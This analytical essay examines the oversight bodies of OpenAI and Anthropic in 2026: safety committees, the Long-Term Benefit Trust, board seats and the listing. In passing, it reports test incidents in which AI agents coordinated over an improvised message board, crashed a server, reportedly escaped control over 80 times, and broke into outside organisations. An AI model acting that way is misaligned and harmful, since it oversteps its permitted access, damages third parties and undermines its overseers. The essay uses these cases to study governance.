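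Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In May an OpenAI team noticed agents using an improvised message board but did not understand its significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cyber tests three days later. The company has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

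Nothing public shows whether anyone told the SSC about these events before the attack. Afterwards OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

If managers did not tell the committee, it was in much the same position as the Johns Hopkins boards in Baltimore, which apparently did not hear what staff in Florida had been reporting for years. But telling the committee might not have been enough, because OpenAI's own staff had misread the signs. In late June, managers could have honestly reported that there had been some odd activity and that experts saw no need to stop. The members would have needed either the raw facts or someone of their own to interpret them.

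A rule that did not depend on anyone's interpretation, like the one Thirlwall proposed for children's deaths, would have helped. OpenAI could tell the SSC within a day whenever an agent gains network access it should not have, even if the staff involved consider the matter closed.

The power to halt releases was also of little use here, because the danger arose while OpenAI was still testing the models. The 2025 agreements cover development as well as release, so the committee probably had the authority to stop the tests. But it could use that authority only if someone recognised the restart on 7 July as a safety decision. If the engineers saw it as a server repair, neither the mission-only rule nor the committee's right of approval would have had any effect.

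### The later pauses

OpenAI then slowed down several times. In August it determined that its forthcoming Astra models might have a critical level of hacking ability and paused training and testing that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety. The company said this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, in an essay summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Late that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after internal safety tests.

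These decisions look more expensive than anything Kolter described, so they are better evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. They are much weaker evidence about its nonprofit board, because it is not publicly clear whether the SSC demanded the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. If managers paused training on their own initiative, they could restart it the same way. But they may have acted partly because they knew the committee could force them to, which outsiders would not be able to see.

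### The case against the committee

In early September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI was keeping its 20 commitments. It judged five commitments met and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, though outsiders could not confirm this. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three. The assessment is fairly measured, although the coalition is not neutral and still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public. The table shows the commitments that bear most directly on the Foundation's oversight.

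| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors | Compliant |
| The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
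| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined |
| The PBC reports publicly each year on its mission | To be determined |

At the time, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. The coalition worries that the same people are supposed to represent both the company and the charity that checks it. OpenAI had agreed to train these directors every year in their separate duties, but training does not remove a conflict of interest.

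When the boards overlap, a director who hears the PBC's commercial plans can ask about their safety at the Foundation, an advantage that Allegheny's largely separate boards lacked. But that director may have already agreed to the plans. Keeping several shared directors while giving Foundation-only members a majority on the SSC would preserve most of the benefit.

The SSC consists of directors who have other jobs. The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive.

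Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC did the research and "ensures safety". His answer is reasonable for research, which needs computing and access to models that only the company has. But under Fama and Jensen's principle, the people who check the company's work would be separate from those who do it. Even two or three analysts who answered to Kolter and not to Altman could read incident reports in full and ask what had happened since.

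The scope of the SSC's authority is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained what counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI could settle much of this criticism by releasing the relevant pages of the contract.

**Outdated rules.** OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe to release. A group of staff judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the SSC depends on insiders' judgements, much as a hospital board depends on its medical staff. The framework specified no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. On 18 August OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, but it had not made the revision when it placed Astra at the critical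 level for cyberattacks on 1 September.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, narrower than its older framework, to comply with California and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new framework. Not For Private Gain fears that the older framework's stricter promises will lapse, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level.

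### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September, days after the coalition's assessment, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's centre for testing AI models. He attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. He is keeping his government post but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

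Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. That is true for votes of the full Foundation board, where the two Foundation-only directors would need four of the nine shared directors to form a majority. Christiano could matter more on the SSC. If its other members are still the four from 2024, he and Kolter would need only one more vote for a majority of the five.

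His expertise may matter more than his vote. Unlike a hospital's lay directors, Kolter and Christiano can both read the technical evidence behind a safety claim. The Foundation said it wanted people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. But two experts with other jobs cannot examine every incident themselves, so the question of staff remains open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has since let outside assessors examine its models and safeguards, but these assessors are not the committee's staff.

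### The missing report and the California lawsuit

The agreements require the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed, but it does not appear to have come out by the end of November. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the SSC had required safeguards, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and what staff it has. The report might not answer those questions, since Ebrahim notes that a public benefit corporation's board decides which benefits and harms to describe.

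On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with already public material. No court has tested these claims yet. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

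OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also said, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. Other laboratories' models have also broken into outside systems during tests, which makes the problem less specific to OpenAI but does not explain why testing resumed on 7 July.

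Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses. He did not use charity law, although his office had negotiated the Foundation's duties a year earlier. The agreements also promised him regular meetings with the leaders of both organisations, but these evidently did not give him the information he wanted.

Bonta's complaint names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it oversees. The introduction refers to both as "OpenAI" and does not separate what the board knew from what managers knew. The case may eventually do so, because California's lawyers can ask Kolter and his colleagues what they heard in May, June and July. The most detailed public account of the SSC's work came from a witness under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

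## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives outsiders a part in its oversight through the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust has up to five trustees, who hold no equity in Anthropic but elect most of the directors on the company's seven-seat board. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but under Anthropic's published rules the trustees can only choose directors who might do so.

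The Trust has also operated alongside public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### How the Trust elects directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this duty is not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and most of the people whom AI might harm are not stockholders. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside a transaction, as a factory's pollution does.

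Anthropic created the Trust as a stockholder with no financial interest in the share price. When a funding round closed in 2023, the company amended its charter to add Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. Class T pays no dividends, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes that number as gradually increasing. The increases depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, and the Trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

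The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, about a year before that limit. *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) dates the change to 14 April, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became a director. Anthropic confirms that the Trust appointed him to the board; he did not become a trustee.

The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The table combines that post with reports on the listing.

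| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Directors in early October 2026 | Who elects them now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Common stockholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) | Stockholders generally, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | Holders of preferred stock, mostly investors | Yasmin Razavi | The same |
| 4 | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust, perhaps with a limit on the fourth seat |

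Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three remaining directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided. The trustees could have protected their majority by filling the vacant seat. A fourth Trust director who agreed with the first three would have made the vote four to three for holding back.

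The possible limit on the fourth seat is more serious. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects only three directors outright. It also nominates a seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Tech Portal gives the Trust four of the seven seats and mentions no such condition. The condition would explain why Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

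If Head Topics is right, the trustees can be sure of only three seats and need a director the founders have accepted to have a majority. The founders could refuse every candidate and leave the seventh seat empty. A seventh director already in office would have some independence, because the trustees also could not remove that person on their own.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, so the Trust is self-perpetuating, like most charity boards. It differs in that its trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company some influence over who oversees it. The extent of that influence depends on whether the company can block a candidate, and the trust agreement that would settle this is not public.

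Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of 21 October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

Shah is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, recently joined OpenAI's safety committee. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic lists it among the fields of expertise for the Trust. Stubbs should be able to tell a well-designed test from a poor one, but the trustees will still need specialists to explain what a test on a new model shows.

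The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. When Anthropic appointed him to the Trust, it stressed that trustees have no financial stake in the company. That rule prevents trustees from profiting as the share price rises, but they can still hope for a job at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company. Still, barring trustees from working there for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove the doubt, with little downside.

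Anthropic's account of the design also insulates the trustees from financial interest but sets no such rule for the directors they elect, who vote on the company's decisions. It notes that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with stockholders, as for-profit hospital systems do. A Trust-elected director who held shares would gain from an early release and lose from a long delay, much like any other director. If the trustees could tell that a director had put the share price first, they could refuse to re-elect that director.

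### Who decides what

The trustees choose the directors for the board seats that the Trust fills, and they advise the directors and executives. The board appoints the chief executive and oversees the company, while executives make the daily decisions about training and releasing models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trustees were there for extreme events, for example to make sure that leaders checked future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

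NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. To stop a release against his wishes, the trustees would have to learn of the danger and, if they could not persuade the existing board, replace one or more directors and wait for the new board to vote. That could easily take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day. The Trust is much better suited to slow judgements, such as whether the chief executive has taken safety seriously over the past year.

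Even a board that moved fast might not prevail. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls the 2023 employee revolt at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff have money at stake too. Most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, and employees other than the founders could sell at most 10 per cent of theirs from the first day. A dismissal in those months would threaten the value of shares that staff could not yet sell.

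Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major actions. The charter's examples include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to loops, who presumes that the Trust would then act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the Trust can also block important decisions, under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. Unlike a veto, notice is useful only if it arrives early enough for directors to act.

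The trustees receive regular safety briefings from Anthropic, but these have a familiar weakness, since the company decides what goes into them. The trustees can also request an outside review of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models, and they approve the choice of reviewers. This is more than the non-executives had at the Countess of Chester. But the reviews there never properly examined the doctors' main suspicion, so the trustees' right to request a review would be more useful if they could also set the questions and receive the full findings.

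### What the listing changed

Just before the listing, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a special share, called Class F. A company they own, the Founder LLC, holds the share and has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. A majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four can outvote all other stockholders combined on these matters.

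Anthropic's founders own a much smaller share of the company than they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the shares each of the seven held at the end of September, including some options, and these add up to about 1.7 billion. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies about 13.3 billion shares. The founders therefore held roughly 13 per cent of the company.

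Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at that price. A safety delay that cut the share price by 1 per cent would cost each of them about $200 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so the personal loss would be nearer $40 million. That is small compared with what they would keep, but the founders and their employees now see the price every day.

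Neither the trustees nor the Trust itself faces such a loss. In this respect the design is cleaner than that of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in the company it oversees. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, but Kahn reports that the fund is separate from the Trust.

The directors will face financial pressure anyway. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the proceeds of the listing, so it could afford to hold back a model for a few months. It might not be able to afford a pause of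 several years unless it could renegotiate the contracts.

Public investors cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, and nobody can take over the company by buying its listed shares. The usual ways of replacing a board are therefore unavailable, whether the board is delaying a model for good reasons or ignoring a danger. If the founders and the Trust's directors are wrong about the same thing, no other stockholders have the votes to correct them.

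### Changing the Trust without its consent

Anthropic calls the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to change it if the design proved bad. Most changes need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But "failsafe" provisions let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers even if the trustees object. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains seats.

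*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written before the Trust had its board majority, mainly objects that stockholders can apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has never demonstrated that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. How easily stockholders could override the Trust depends on the size of the supermajority required and on who counts towards it, and Anthropic's description gives neither.

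When loops read the company's charter in October, it had no provision for stockholders to override the Trust, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. The failsafe must therefore be in another document, probably the trust agreement. The charter also refers to a voting agreement, which is not public either and could require the Trust to choose directors in certain ways.

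The details of the failsafe matter more since the founders received their special share. Suppose, as an invented example, that stockholders with 75 per cent of all votes can override the trustees. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts, they need another 24.9 points, about half of the votes everyone else holds, and nobody can reach 75 per cent without them. The failsafe would then protect the Trust well against outside investors but much less well against the founders. If the special share does not count, the founders would need three-quarters of the other votes, which is far harder to get.

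Publishing both agreements would resolve most of this. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep some clauses private, but it is hard to see why the override threshold should be one. A trustee who knows the founders could abolish the Trust might hesitate to oppose them, and outsiders cannot judge how likely that is without knowing the threshold.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, has said that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. That seems right, and two events in 2026 came close to such a test.

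### The February rewrite and the July incidents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not adequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

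Weakening a safety promise because of competition is very close to what the Trust was meant to scrutinise. The trustees may have agreed with the change. If one careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and a trustee could sincerely believe that this would be worse for humanity. Or they may have objected and lost, since their directors did not have a majority until April. There seems to be no public account of what they advised. The change is therefore poor evidence that the Trust failed, but it doesn't show that the Trust works either. A one-page statement of the trustees' view would have helped outsiders more than further description of the share classes.

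Dario Amodei has since moved back towards the old promise, at least in words. In an essay of 12 September, he urged the whole industry to slow down and wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). On the day of the listing, he pledged to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also promised not to bend to business or political pressure. These are strong commitments, but they let the company decide when it is confident enough.

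The second event began with misconfigured cybersecurity tests, during which Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed the incidents, which went back to April, on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

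Pausing training is costly, so Anthropic took the incidents seriously. It is not known whether the Trust had any part in the pause. Anthropic could show this by disclosing when its staff first learned of a breach, when they told the trustees, and when the trustees first discussed it. If the trustees heard only shortly before the public did, their regular briefings had not covered the most important safety news of the summer.

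The Trust was also short of people. One of its board seats had been empty since May, Cuéllar left in August, and two of the five trustee posts were vacant by October, before Stubbs joined. Three trustees with other jobs can read an incident report, but they have less time to question it than five would.

In another dispute that year, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and the defence secretary threatened to end a $200 million contract unless the company removed its restrictions. The dispute showed a limit in the design of the Trust, which Anthropic built mainly to balance the influence of stockholders and which gives trustees no special means of resisting a government.

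### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Amodei's September essay also proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI developer. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and that Altman pledged to match it. OpenAI has since described a first phase of such assessments, but Anthropic's progress is less clear.

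Evaluators of this kind could give the trustees information that does not pass through the executives, which the hospital boards in earlier sections mostly lacked. But if the evaluators report to the managers whose work they examine, the trustees may receive only a summary. The evaluators would be more useful if they sent the same report to the trustees and the managers at the same time, and if the company could not end their access without the Trust's consent. The trustees already approve the reviewers of risk reports, so giving them a similar say over these evaluators would be a small step.

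The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but has less force, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

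Anthropic already has a board committee of the kind the accord describes. KSL reports that Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which a company must prove that a product is safe before selling it. Liddell is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Neither is an AI researcher, and the committee has no third member to break a tie.
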